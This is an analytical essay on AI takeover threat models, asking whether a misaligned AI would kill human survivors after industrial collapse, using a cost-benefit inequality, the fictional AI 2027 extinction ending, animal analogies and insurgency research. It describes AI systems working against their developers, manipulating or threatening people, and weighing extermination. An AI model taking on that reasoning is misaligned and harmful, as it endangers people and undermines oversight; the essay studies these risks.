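# Would surviving humans still threaten an AI after industrial society collapses?

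## What is the argument that an AI could ignore the survivors?

In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended would seize effectively all power from humans. Some writers on AI risk think the claim that such a takeover would lead to human extinction needs its own defence, though discussions often treat the two as one. On their view, the AI has to defeat governments, armies and industries. The survivors would then be small bands living off the land, who would matter to the AI about as much as chimpanzees or deer matter to us.

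### Takeover, collapse and extinction

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs ending up with effectively all power while no human group controls them. The definition excludes cases where the AIs simply bought that power through deals they largely honoured. It does not require anyone to die. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes uses the word "defeat" just as broadly, to cover killing, enslavement and forcible containment, the last two of which leave people alive.

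Industrial collapse is the lasting loss of large cities, governments, power grids and long supply chains, with some people still alive. A large enough nuclear war might cause one without any AI being involved. An AI that took over the world might prevent a collapse by keeping the power stations and factories running, and would have good reason to if it depended on them.

Extinction is the death of every human. Greenblatt's definition also requires that the takeover cause the deaths and that they occur within 300 years of it. Forecasters sometimes use a looser standard. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists and practised forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes, extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The difference matters more here than in most contexts, because the dispute is over the fate of a few thousand people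 in remote valleys.

The argument about survivors applies if the AI has taken over, industrial society is gone, and some humans are still alive. Greenblatt doubts that the answer should change what anyone does now, since a takeover would leave humans powerless whether or not it killed them all. But the answer does matter for what people mean when they say that misaligned AI would kill everyone, and for whether they are justified in saying it.

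### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Human power lies in states, armies and industry, so scattered individuals can do little.
2. The AI can run without human industry.
3. Survivors cannot rebuild in time to matter.
4. Killing the remaining people would gain the AI little.

Therefore the AI has no need to kill everyone, though it might still do so.

The claim about scattered individuals starts from the fact that modern force depends on supply chains. A fighter aircraft needs fuel, spare parts and a trained ground crew, and each of those depends on further suppliers. Without these supply chains, most of what makes a country dangerous stops working, however many of its citizens are alive and angry. The usual historical precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, where invaders with a few large advantages (steel, gunpowder, resistance to disease)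 brought down a state that rested on fragile alliances. That supports half of the premise, because it illustrates how fast a state can fall to an opponent with no magical powers. But the conquered population was still there afterwards, and the Spanish went on facing revolts.

Karnofsky's arithmetic in Cold Takes gives some idea of how many AIs the survivors could face. It uses cost estimates from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, and supposes that the first AI able to do nearly any job a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036. The computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the copies have earned any money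 to buy more hardware. On this account, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of the humans.

By that measure, a collapse makes an already lopsided contest hopeless for humans, because it reduces both their numbers and their resources. But the measure is about who would win a war, not about the residual threat, which is the chance that survivors could later damage, delay or defeat the AI. A small group that disabled something the AI could not quickly replace would do far more harm than its size would suggest.

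The claim that the AI can run without human industry can be made more exact with the term "self-sufficient AI". Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposed it in January 2026 as a milestone to replace vaguer terms such as "artificial general intelligence". A self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Its AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Collier's interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, includes a plainer version from Cotra, in which the systems can keep increasing their numbers without any thinking or physical work from people.

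To pass this test, an AI would need physical equipment as well as intelligence. It might know how to run a power grid and still fail because nobody had built the robots to do it. Cotra judged that the AIs of early 2026 clearly lacked the necessary abilities, but that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

Planned Obsolescence allows that AIs might seize the world and hold it securely before they are self-sufficient, while people still did key physical jobs for them. They would need to be self-sufficient only before killing the last human, since otherwise they wouldn't survive either. So an AI could ignore the survivors only if its own industry were running before ours collapsed. If the collapse comes first, the AI is in trouble along with everyone else, and its best hope may be to get the surviving engineers and electricians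 back to work. It then has a strong reason to keep people alive and can't ignore them.

The third premise is about whether survivors could recover "in time to matter". They would first have to regain their numbers, then agriculture, then industry. "In time" is relative to the AI, so the argument depends on how fast a machine economy could grow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the coming years, supposes that a fully robotic economy would at first double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the human economy. At that rate, the AI's industry would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. A human economy growing at its modern pace would be about 40 per cent larger after the same decade, and the economy of survivors who had lost their cities would grow more slowly than that.

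The argument that an AI could ignore the survivors would be nearly conclusive if the danger they posed depended on the size of their economy, but they might also build or restart a second powerful AI that could compete with the one in charge. Starting a rival AI might not require rebuilding all of industry. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Survivors with a stored copy, some working hardware and a source of electricity would be much closer to having a rival AI than a farming economy would suggest. How close depends on what survives and for how long, and on whether a published model could compete with an AI that had already taken over the world.

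The last premise is that killing the rest would gain the AI little. The Redwood Research notes estimate that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so killing them would save at most that much. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe us out, presents an opposing argument. Its page *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* compares people to horses after the arrival of engines. A few horses stayed useful, and others had owners who loved them. The page argues that people could not stay useful, because the AI could always get more out of our matter and energy by rearranging them into something else.

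These positions are closer than they sound. Even a billionth is more than nothing, so an AI that was wholly indifferent to people would take it if doing so used no resources. The premise therefore holds only if hunting down the last survivors would use more resources than it gained, or if the AI cares about them at least slightly.

It helps to write the comparison down. Let *p* be the chance that survivors ever do the AI serious harm, *L* the size of that loss, *g* whatever else the AI gains from their deaths, and *c* the cost of finding and killing them. A deliberate hunt is worth it to the AI when

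*p* × *L* + *g* > *c*

The premises about scattered individuals, machine industry and slow recovery are meant to show that *p* is close to zero. The premise about small gains implies that *g* is low. *L* is a problem for the argument because the AI might lose everything it hopes to have, and then *pL* is large enough to matter even if *p* is very small.

A more common argument for survivors concerns *c*. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an introductory article on the question, cites a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who thought the most common argument made there against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everybody. The article notes that humans have survived every disaster so far, and that careful modelling suggests many people would survive even a global nuclear war. That is decent evidence about disasters that run their course and stop,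 but an AI could keep looking for survivors for decades.

The two arguments also apply to different AIs. If the AI is weak, hunting the survivors takes a lot of effort, but they may be a real danger to it. A very strong AI has little to fear from them and could also find them easily. Anyone who relies on both arguments at once has to explain why an AI strong enough to be safe from the survivors couldn't search a mountain range for them.

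### Why an AI might kill people at all

The Redwood Research notes divide the possible causes of death into three categories, which are quite useful for judging how much the argument can establish.

An AI might kill large numbers of people because they threaten it, since this could raise its chance of winning or help it hold on to power afterwards. Greenblatt expects this to be worse with less capable AIs, which would find it harder to ensure victory by gentler means. Greenblatt adds that an AI without total dominance might go on to exterminate most people because they still threatened it slightly. The argument that an AI could ignore the survivors, if correct, removes this motive only for the period after the collapse. Even if the AI had no need to kill everyone, the fighting that caused the collapse may already have killed billions.

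People might also die because they are in the way. An AI that is expanding its industry as fast as it can might heat the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or build over the land that people live on. Such by-product deaths could happen even if people were harmless and the AI gained little from killing them, because it would gain from the expansion itself. The inequality above does not apply, since the AI never considers a hunt. To spare people, the AI would need a reason to limit its expansion, beyond having no reason to attack.

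Finally, the AI might want to kill people or do something equivalent, such as altering them without their consent until they were no longer recognisably themselves. The material and tasks that developers use to train AI systems are full of humans, so a system whose training went wrong could end up with strange preferences about humans in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but not negligible. For such an AI, *g* is large, so the premise that the gain is small is false.

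So even if survivors really could never threaten the AI, only one of the three motives goes away.

### The survivors in *AI 2027*

Most writing on the subject stays abstract, but the race ending of *AI 2027*, the darker of its two endings, follows events down to the last people alive. It is a hard test of the argument because its humans are about as unthreatening as humans could be.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using an AI called Agent-4 after its researchers find signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which includes gathering resources and eliminating potential threats. By the end of 2027, humans have probably lost their last plausible chance of keeping control. Industrial society does not collapse, and over the next two years most diseases become curable, everyone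 receives a luxurious basic income, and a robot economy spreads through special industrial zones and out over the sea. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then agree to merge their aims in a joint successor, Consensus-1. People know that the machines could overpower them at any time, but most stop worrying about it.

In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors in submarines and people who had prepared bunkers.

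The first two premises hold in this world, where individuals can do nothing and the AI has no use for human industry. Everyone dies anyway, and the motive given for the main killing is that people were in the way. That motive doesn't easily explain the drones, since a submarine crew takes up no land that a solar farm could use. A likelier explanation is that Consensus-1 inherits its values from its parents, one of which existed to eliminate potential threats, so it kills even people who are probably harmless.

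The story has limits as evidence. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, but it compares its guesses about the late stages to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and it claims no particular attachment to this branch over the others explored. It does show that there is no contradiction in an AI killing every last human even though they pose no danger to it.

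It also passes straight from prosperity to extinction, with no period in which bands of survivors live among the ruins while the AI does other things. At least one forecaster thinks such a period is improbable in general. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction, and he thinks outcomes in between are much less likely than Greenblatt does. Part of his reasoning is that people would fight back if runaway industry were killing them incidentally, unless they had lost all their power almost at once.

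If that is right, the argument about survivors applies only to the few cases where an AI takes over violently enough to end industrial society, then sees no need to pursue the survivors. If the AI destroys cities and governments because humans resist it, it has the same reason to attack any survivors who keep resisting. If nobody resists, it is less clear why the AI would have destroyed the cities.

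## How far does the comparison with chimpanzees and deer hold?

People could wipe out chimpanzees, but no government tries, because chimpanzees don't threaten cities or armies and a campaign against them would gain very little. If the comparison holds, an AI would reason the same way about scattered bands of humans. Those humans could still fare badly, because a stronger species can ruin a weaker one without deciding to, for example by cutting down the forest it lives in.

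Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a very similar comparison as a warning. In his "gorilla problem", the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to us about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (reprinted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024). Russell (2022) states the problem more generally in *If We Succeed*: intelligence gives us power over other species, and we are going to build systems more intelligent than ourselves, so we need a way to keep power over them forever.

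Russell is warning people who can still decide what to build, and for them, living at the mercy of something stronger is already the disaster. The argument about survivors concerns what the stronger party does after that disaster. Someone could accept everything Russell says and still expect an AI to leave some people alive, since there are still gorillas. But IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where Russell makes the same point about chimpanzees, also mentions the species that people have already wiped out, many of which were no threat to anyone.

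### Chimpanzees

Roko, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, puts the fall in chimpanzee numbers at 80 per cent. That figure is right for one of the four subspecies, though the fall took much less than a century. Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017) reports that a team led by Hjalmar Kühl found the western chimpanzee of West Africa had lost more than 80 per cent of its population in about 25 years. About 52,800 remained by 2014, according to Rainforest Rescue's *Situation of western chimpanzees deteriorating dramatically*.

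A fall of 80 per cent is harder to support for the species as a whole. *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), the species' entry in the main international register of threatened wildlife, gives estimates for each subspecies that add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 animals. Nobody counted chimpanzees in 1900. The website AnimalSake gives figures of more than a million then and fewer than 200,000 now, which would be a fall of 80 per cent, but it cites no source for the first number, and the second is too low. If there were a million in 1900, the population has fallen by between a half and two thirds. A fall of 80 per cent would require a starting population of around two million.

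The low modern figure seems to date from 2003, when the estimate for the whole species was 172,700 to 299,700. The newer total is higher partly because it includes a large population in the north of the Democratic Republic of Congo, outside the area where biologists had thought the species lived. The higher total doesn't mean that chimpanzees are recovering, and Humle and colleagues suspect that the population will shrink by more than half between 1975 and 2050. So Roko's number is probably too high for the species, but a loss of half or more is large enough to support the comparison.

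The causes matter more to the argument than the exact percentage. Poaching is the greatest threat to most chimpanzees. Hunters usually shoot chimpanzees they happen to come across, but sometimes seek them out because they carry more meat than a small antelope. Farming, logging and mining destroy the forest, and West Africa had lost more than 80 per cent of its original forest cover by the early 2000s. Ebola has killed large numbers in Gabon and Congo. People also kill chimpanzees, sometimes with poison, for raiding crops, and this is the only one of these causes that has anything to do with chimpanzees being a threat.

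Every country where chimpanzees live bans killing, capturing or trading them, yet they have almost certainly disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo. Gabon lost half of its great apes between 1983 and 2000 (Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues, 2016). Chimpanzees breed too slowly to make up heavy losses, so hunting often wipes out a local population. A female usually has her first infant at 13 or 14 and, if it survives, her next about five to seven years later.

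The chimpanzees of Central Africa are perhaps the closest match to human survivors, who are supposed to be safe because they are remote. Until the mid-1990s, much of the region was roadless forest with few people in it. Logging companies now have concessions over almost all the unprotected dry-land forest in the central chimpanzee's range, and hunters come in along the logging roads. An AI's mines and power lines could open up a mountain valley in the same way. The parallel is incomplete, because the roads lead to chimpanzee deaths only when hunters use them, and an AI's construction machines wouldn't hunt for meat. But it does suggest that a remote area can stop being safe even if nobody has looked for the animals living there.

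Chimpanzee populations are stable in some places, including Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda, the Mahale region of Tanzania and several protected forests in Uganda. In most of these places, people have made an effort to protect them. This weakens the hopeful version of the comparison, in which survivors are safe because the AI is indifferent to them, since the chimpanzees that do best are ones that humans care about at least a little. Whether an AI would care even that much about survivors is a separate question from whether they could hurt it.

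### Deer and wolves

White-tailed deer have done much better, though they had nearly vanished from the United States around 1900. Pesquisa FAPESP's *White-tailed deer populations recover* puts their number at 300,000 at the start of the twentieth century, and Hewitt (2016), in *Hunters and the conservation and management of white-tailed deer*, puts it at 500,000. Hunting had surged between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, when deerskin clothing was in strong demand. Settlers shot deer because they were worth money and nobody limited how many a hunter could take, not because they were dangerous.

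There are now between 30 and 35 million white-tailed deer, at least sixty times as many. Conservation Frontlines' *From Success to Strain* credits the recovery to the Lacey Act of 1900, a federal law against trade in illegally killed wildlife, along with state hunting rules and the regrowth of the eastern forests. Hewitt gives most of the credit to hunters, who paid for conservation, helped enforce the rules and moved deer into areas that had lost them. Briefly's *How white-tailed deer came back from the brink of extinction* adds that people had eliminated the deer's main predators.

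Deer at these numbers do a lot of harm. They eat crops and browse young trees so heavily that forests fail to regrow. About 200 people die in the United States each year in vehicle collisions with animals, mostly deer. Even so, nobody tries to exterminate them. State agencies use hunting seasons to hold the population down to what Hewitt calls its ecological and cultural carrying capacity, roughly the number the land can feed and the number the neighbours will tolerate. In many areas, hunters have difficulty keeping the numbers in check, according to West Virginia University's *White-tailed Deer*.

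People treated wolves very differently because wolves ate sheep and cattle, even though they have killed very few people in North America, far fewer than deer have. The English colonies were paying bounties for dead wolves by the 1630s. States and ranchers continued the practice, and from 1915 the federal government employed its own hunters. By the mid-twentieth century, wolves were gone from almost all of the United States except Alaska and a corner of the upper Midwest. They survived in Alaska and Canada, where there was less livestock to protect and far more wilderness to search. In Britain and Ireland, which are small and full of sheep, people had killed all the wolves by the end of the eighteenth century.

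This fits the condition set out earlier, that a hunt is worth it when *p* × *L* + *g* > *c*. With wolves, *p* was close to 1, because a pack near a sheep farm was almost certain to take sheep. *L* was small, at most a rancher's livelihood, but traps and bounties were cheap and few people then valued wolves. With deer, the harm is larger if one counts human lives, but *g* is negative because millions of people enjoy hunting or watching deer and would lose something if they disappeared. So people tolerate some harm from animals and cull them when it grows. They exterminate a species when its harm is costly, killing it is cheap and few people value it.

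Wolves are a worrying precedent for human survivors, because people killed them for attacking livestock even though they posed no threat to any government. The argument that an AI could ignore the survivors usually focuses on whether they could defeat it, which may be the wrong standard. The AI might kill them merely because they regularly damaged a few of its machines, if it could find them easily. The later history of wolves is more encouraging. American federal law has protected them since the 1970s, and in 1995 biologists began releasing them in Yellowstone National Park. Wolves still killed sheep, but many Americans had come to want them back and prevailed politically over the ranchers.

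No single decision-maker controlled what happened to any of the three species. Loggers, poachers, ranchers and park wardens all wanted different things, and some animals survived because the people who wanted them dead could not get their way everywhere. A group of AIs with conflicting aims might leave humans similar chances to survive. One AI with consistent goals, or several that had agreed to act together, would leave them fewer.

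### What people have that animals lack

Chimpanzees did not build humans on purpose. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that chimpanzees should be careful about building humans if they have the choice, and that humans do have such a choice because they will control much of the process by which new intelligent agents are created. Survivors of a takeover would know that this control had not prevented it, but they would also remember that humans had built AI before. They might conceivably build or restart a rival AI, whereas no ape could create a second human species to compete with the first.

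The comparison also understates what survivors would know. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) calls it deceptive because two of the differences between people and chimpanzees are "zero-to-one" differences, which can arise only once. People have symbolic language, which can describe the orbit of a planet or the evolution of a species, and chimpanzees have no equivalent. People also improve on their ancestors' inventions. Many other animals use tools, but they don't build up a technology over generations. An AI might understand physics far better than we do, but we would still be in a very different position from an animal that knows no physics.

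The point about language applies quite well to survivors. They could work out what the AI depended on, teach it to their children and write it down. A farmer who once worked for a power company, for example, would know that computers need electricity and roughly what it takes to supply it. By contrast, a chimpanzee watching a logging crew does not know that a company, a road budget or a market for timber exists.

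The point about technology carries over less well, because a collapse would take technology away. Vinding attributes human power to networks of people and the things they have made, and says that the human brain "does not accomplish much in isolation". This suggests that a few hundred people in a valley would struggle to accomplish much. The discussion under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies that lost the ability to make complex things such as boats once they had become too small and isolated. Books would slow this kind of loss if people kept teaching their children to read them. The comparison with chimpanzees offers no evidence about whether survivors could use books to rebuild industry, because chimpanzees never had an industry to regain.

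Vinding also uses chess to argue that the distance between humans and the best possible intelligence may be smaller than the comparison with chimpanzees implies. The highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, is more than 2,500 points above an early beginner's but only about 700 below an estimate for the best possible machine. A player rated 700 points lower than an opponent can still expect to win about 1.5 per cent of the time. Even if chess is typical of other skills, which Vinding doesn't claim, this offers survivors little reassurance, because chess players start with equal pieces and survivors would have lost most of their resources.

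Unlike chimpanzees and deer, people can also bargain. In the essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want. The title is a common reply to anyone who hopes that a powerful AI might trade with us, and the usual reasoning is that humans are so far above ants that ants have nothing we want. Grace suggests that ants could clean the inside of pipes, drive other insects off crops or look for leaks inside a wall, and that they might do it for sugar. By Grace's rough figures, a colony of a million could clear up the crumbs in a small cafeteria for about five dollars a day, probably less than a human cleaner would cost. An AI could tell us what it wanted, and even a simple message could be enough for a deal, just as many people would gladly leave honey in the garden if the ants agreed to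 stay out of the house.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace's essay. It makes the same argument as the page about horses, that a sufficiently capable AI could make better partners out of our atoms. Soares thinks even cows are safe only for now, because we don't yet have the skill to turn their parts into something more useful to us than a cow. The argument is persuasive about labour, at least once the AI has its own robots and no longer needs surviving engineers.

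But survivors could also offer to stay away, which is closer to what we would want from ants. Ranchers had to choose between losing sheep and killing wolves because wolves couldn't agree to leave the sheep alone in exchange for their lives, whereas people could agree to keep off a solar farm. Killing the survivors would also keep them off it, so the offer helps them only if accepting it would take less from the AI than hunting them would. It might well take less, since the AI would give up very little besides some land.

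Such a deal would be hard to rely on. Scattered bands have no common government, so a promise made in one valley would not bind people in the next. Some people might agree and then plan an attack, whereas wolves can't lie about their intentions. The survivors also could not punish the AI for breaking its word. Language therefore makes people easier to live with than wolves but harder to trust, and which matters more probably depends on how closely the AI can watch them.

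### Does intelligence explain why people dominate chimpanzees?

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the industrial revolution multiplied that power again. Chapman thinks it almost certain that people had not become innately more intelligent in the meantime. If so, most of our power over chimpanzees must come from something other than innate intelligence, although the comparison usually assumes that intelligence explains it.

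Other animals give Chapman some support. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees share their habitat with lions and leopards, which quite often kill them, although chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent. Carlsmith similarly remarks that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence does not reliably give a species control over less intelligent species nearby. It may do so above some threshold, perhaps once a species can store and build on what it learns, but humans are the only species known to have crossed it.

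If Chapman is right, the claim that people without industry are weak becomes more plausible. The survivors would be as intelligent as their grandparents who ran power grids, but their intelligence would help them much less than one might think. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter with a physics degree admits to having no idea how to make bronze or stone tools. Most people alive today would be in the same position, and many of them would starve before they learned.

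Chapman overstates the case. Hunter-gatherers cooked their food, made clothing and taught their children elaborate skills, which helped them spread across every continent except Antarctica while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Many of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although researchers still argue about how much hunting and climate each contributed. People without industry have been much more formidable than chimpanzees, which is a reason not to equate the survivors with them, though the difference may matter little against drones and factories.

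The same objection applies to the AI. If power comes from accumulated technology, an AI without factories, power stations or robots would be weak however intelligent it was. Anyone who argues that survivors would be weak because they had lost their industry can't also assume that the AI would stay powerful without industry because it is intelligent. The balance of power after a collapse would depend on how much working industry each side had left.

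An AI would have a large advantage over early humans because it would start with most of what people have written down, rather than spending thousands of years accumulating knowledge. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, as another commenter in the same discussion notes, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. With computers and electricity, it could use what it knows to build an industry much faster than any human society has. But an AI would stop running if it lost the power grid, while people could still gather food and plant crops.

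## Could small groups of survivors still do serious harm?

The German occupation of the Netherlands in 1940 and the Spanish defeat of the Aztecs are good evidence that a state can fall quickly, but weaker evidence about what the people left behind could do. Defenders of the argument about survivors often cite both conquests to support its first premise, that human power lies in states and armies and that resistance ends when they fall. On this view, people who have lost their industry should be easy to beat, because the balance of power depends on working industry.

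### Rotterdam, May 1940

In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied to a study by the American research organisation RAND, which had concluded that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. The Observatory argued that conquerors seldom need to, because the remaining people give up once a conqueror has shown enough strength and disabled enough of the opposing forces. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million, before the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI with that kind of control could then cause human extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

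DutchNews' *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022) reports that the figure of 1,150 includes everyone known to have died in five days of fighting in the city, among them 210 Dutch and 125 German soldiers. On 14 May, the day of the heaviest bombing, 711 people died. About 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign as a whole, and adding them to Rotterdam's civilian dead gives a ratio between 0.03 and 0.04 per cent. That is still tiny, so the Observatory's point still holds.

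The example doesn't carry over well to an AI that survivors think will kill them all, because the Dutch expected surrender to spare them. According to Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam*, the Germans had threatened that morning to bomb the city unless the Dutch surrendered, and the bombers arrived while Dutch commanders were still negotiating. Germany then threatened to destroy Utrecht as well, according to Google Arts & Culture's *German bombing of Rotterdam*. The Dutch gave up late that afternoon, expecting to save Utrecht and go on living under occupation. A threat like this works only on people who believe that giving in will spare them. Survivors who thought an AI meant to kill them anyway would have no reason to stop fighting.

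The Netherlands could still fight after it surrendered. The queen and the cabinet had already left for London, and the Dutch navy, merchant ships and colonies stayed in the war. At home, hundreds of thousands of people went on strike in the spring of 1943 after the Germans ordered Dutch soldiers they had released in 1940 back into captivity. Many of the strikers had put up with the original terms for three years and resisted when the terms got worse. The Germans broke the strike by force.

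But the occupation also supports the Observatory's point about control. The Nazis went on to murder about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, more than 100,000 people, with help from Dutch officials and police. When the mass deportations began in 1942, no Dutch army was left to stop them. So a surrender that spares most people at first can make later killing much easier. The occupation ended because foreign armies arrived, and nobody could count on that after a worldwide collapse.

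### The fall of the Aztec empire

In *Stuxnet not Skynet*, Roko argues that an AI would not need exotic technology to defeat humanity. Roko expects a much more intelligent AI to defeat governments and armies as the Spanish defeated the Aztec state, and thinks that individual people "will present almost no resistance" after that.

Historians give much of the credit for the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to Spain's Indigenous allies. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, roughly a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other Indigenous states that resented Aztec rule. Smallpox had reached the capital the year before, and it killed the emperor Cuitláhuac months after the Aztecs had driven the Spanish out of the city, inflicting heavy losses. Historians still dispute how much each factor mattered, but so few invaders probably could not have won in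 1521 without their allies.

The example therefore shows the danger of divided victims more than the power of superior weapons. An AI could look for allies too. Cold Takes lists manipulation, threats and genuine promises of better treatment later among the ways it might recruit people. After a collapse, people would give up a great deal of information about who was hiding where in exchange for antibiotics or grain.

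The resistance that followed the conquest is more relevant to survivors than the siege. A large revolt broke out in western Mexico in 1540, and the Spanish needed about two years and another army made up mostly of Indigenous allies to suppress it. The Itza Maya kept an independent kingdom in the forests of what is now northern Guatemala until 1697, 176 years after the Aztec capital fell. They never came close to endangering Spanish rule in Mexico, and for most of that time the Spanish left them alone. The Spanish conquered the kingdom after a governor of Yucatán set out to build a road to Guatemala that had to pass through it.

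The Itza are about the best historical case for ignoring survivors, but the Spanish eventually conquered them, so their history gives little reason to think survivors would be safe in the long term. Even this comparison is too optimistic about how an AI would treat survivors, since the Spanish wanted labourers, taxpayers and converts, and so had reasons to keep the people they conquered alive.

### When weaker forces win

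Two conquests are too few to show how often people keep fighting effectively after a stronger power takes over. Studies of insurgencies, in which armed groups outside the state fight a long campaign against a government, cover many more cases. RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013), by Christopher Paul and colleagues, examined all 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010. It recorded nearly 300 factors for each war and looked for those associated with government victory. The main comparison left out 12 wars, nearly all because the end of colonial rule or apartheid had largely decided them. Insurgents came out ahead in 31 of the other 59.

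Every government that won showed real commitment to winning, adapted when the insurgents changed their methods, and cut what the study calls tangible support (recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and places to shelter). No losing government did all three. Popular support mattered less, and governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the insurgents' tangible support but the insurgents kept their popular support.

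Anyone who searches hundreds of factors in 59 wars is likely to find a combination that separates winners from losers perfectly, so that result needs some caution. The finding about support looks sturdier, because an earlier RAND study, *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, came to much the same conclusion. It covered 89 insurgencies, many of them the same wars. Insurgents backed by a foreign government won about two wars for every one they lost, but only one for every four they lost when that government withdrew its help completely. Insurgents also rarely survived without some kind of sanctuary. Connable and Libicki warn that these are correlations, and that removing one factor won't necessarily end a war.

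*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) has the longest historical record, covering 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Great powers beat insurgents in 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and in only 40 per cent afterwards, if draws count as failures. States lost more often when the insurgents had outside support and when the state was a foreign occupier. Rough terrain made no detectable difference. This needn't contradict Connable and Libicki on sanctuary, because a border that pursuers are unwilling to cross can stop them altogether, whereas steep terrain slows them down.

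Lyall and Wilson attribute the change to mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies took their food from local people, often by force, and in doing so learned who was who. Modern armies bring their own supplies in trucks and often can't tell a fighter from a farmer, so they punish the wrong people and make new enemies. Taken at face value, this suggests that an army made up entirely of machines would be terrible at fighting insurgents.

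That would be a mistake, I think, for reasons that have little to do with how good the machines' sensors are.

An army has to tell fighters from farmers only if it wants to spare the farmers or win them over. An AI that wanted neither could treat everyone in a valley as an enemy. Later research also has not settled what role machines play. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relation between how mechanised forces were and how many civilians they killed between 1989 and 2016. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq, argues that researchers should look at how an army uses its forces as well as how many vehicles it has.

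Treating everyone as an enemy often backfires on governments. Of the 33 governments in *Paths to Victory* that combined escalating repression with collective punishment, 23 lost. But Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas point out that scholars disagree about whether violence against civilians is generally counterproductive. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which the British won after burning farms and moving civilians into camps, where tens of thousands died. Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

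When brutality backfires, it is usually because it drives bystanders to join the insurgents, and few bystanders would be left after a collapse. An AI might also be more brutal than nearly any government has been. Lyall and Wilson say their count of nineteenth-century insurgencies is surely too low, especially if states destroyed some groups along with their whole societies. Those missing cases, all of which the insurgents lost, may be the closest match to an AI willing to kill everyone.

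### What a collapse would take away

Survivors would have lost most of what has helped insurgents win. No foreign government would send them weapons or money, unless part of a state had survived somewhere. Borders would not protect them, because the AI could cross one without offending a neighbouring state. They could still hide in remote places, but only if the AI wasn't searching very hard. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that Western counterinsurgency methods are likely to work only against small insurgencies without support from across a border, which describes bands of survivors almost exactly.

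Small groups of survivors would also have few people to hide among. A guerrilla can blend into a city of a million, but a dozen armed people in an empty countryside are easy to spot. Hiding would be easier if the AI still needed human workers to keep its machines running, because it would have to let people move around its most important sites, and any of them could be a saboteur. Survivors would therefore be more dangerous to an AI that depends on human labour, though it would also have the strongest reason to keep them alive.

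The largest difference between fighting an AI and fighting a state may be political. Insurgents who win usually do so by making the war so draining and unpopular that the other side withdraws. They seldom destroy its army. Lyall and Wilson cite the Algerian independence movement, which was militarily ineffective against France but won by influencing French politics. An AI has no voters to turn against the war, and it might have nowhere to withdraw to. It could decide that one valley wasn't worth the trouble, but the survivors there would gain nothing beyond being left alone.

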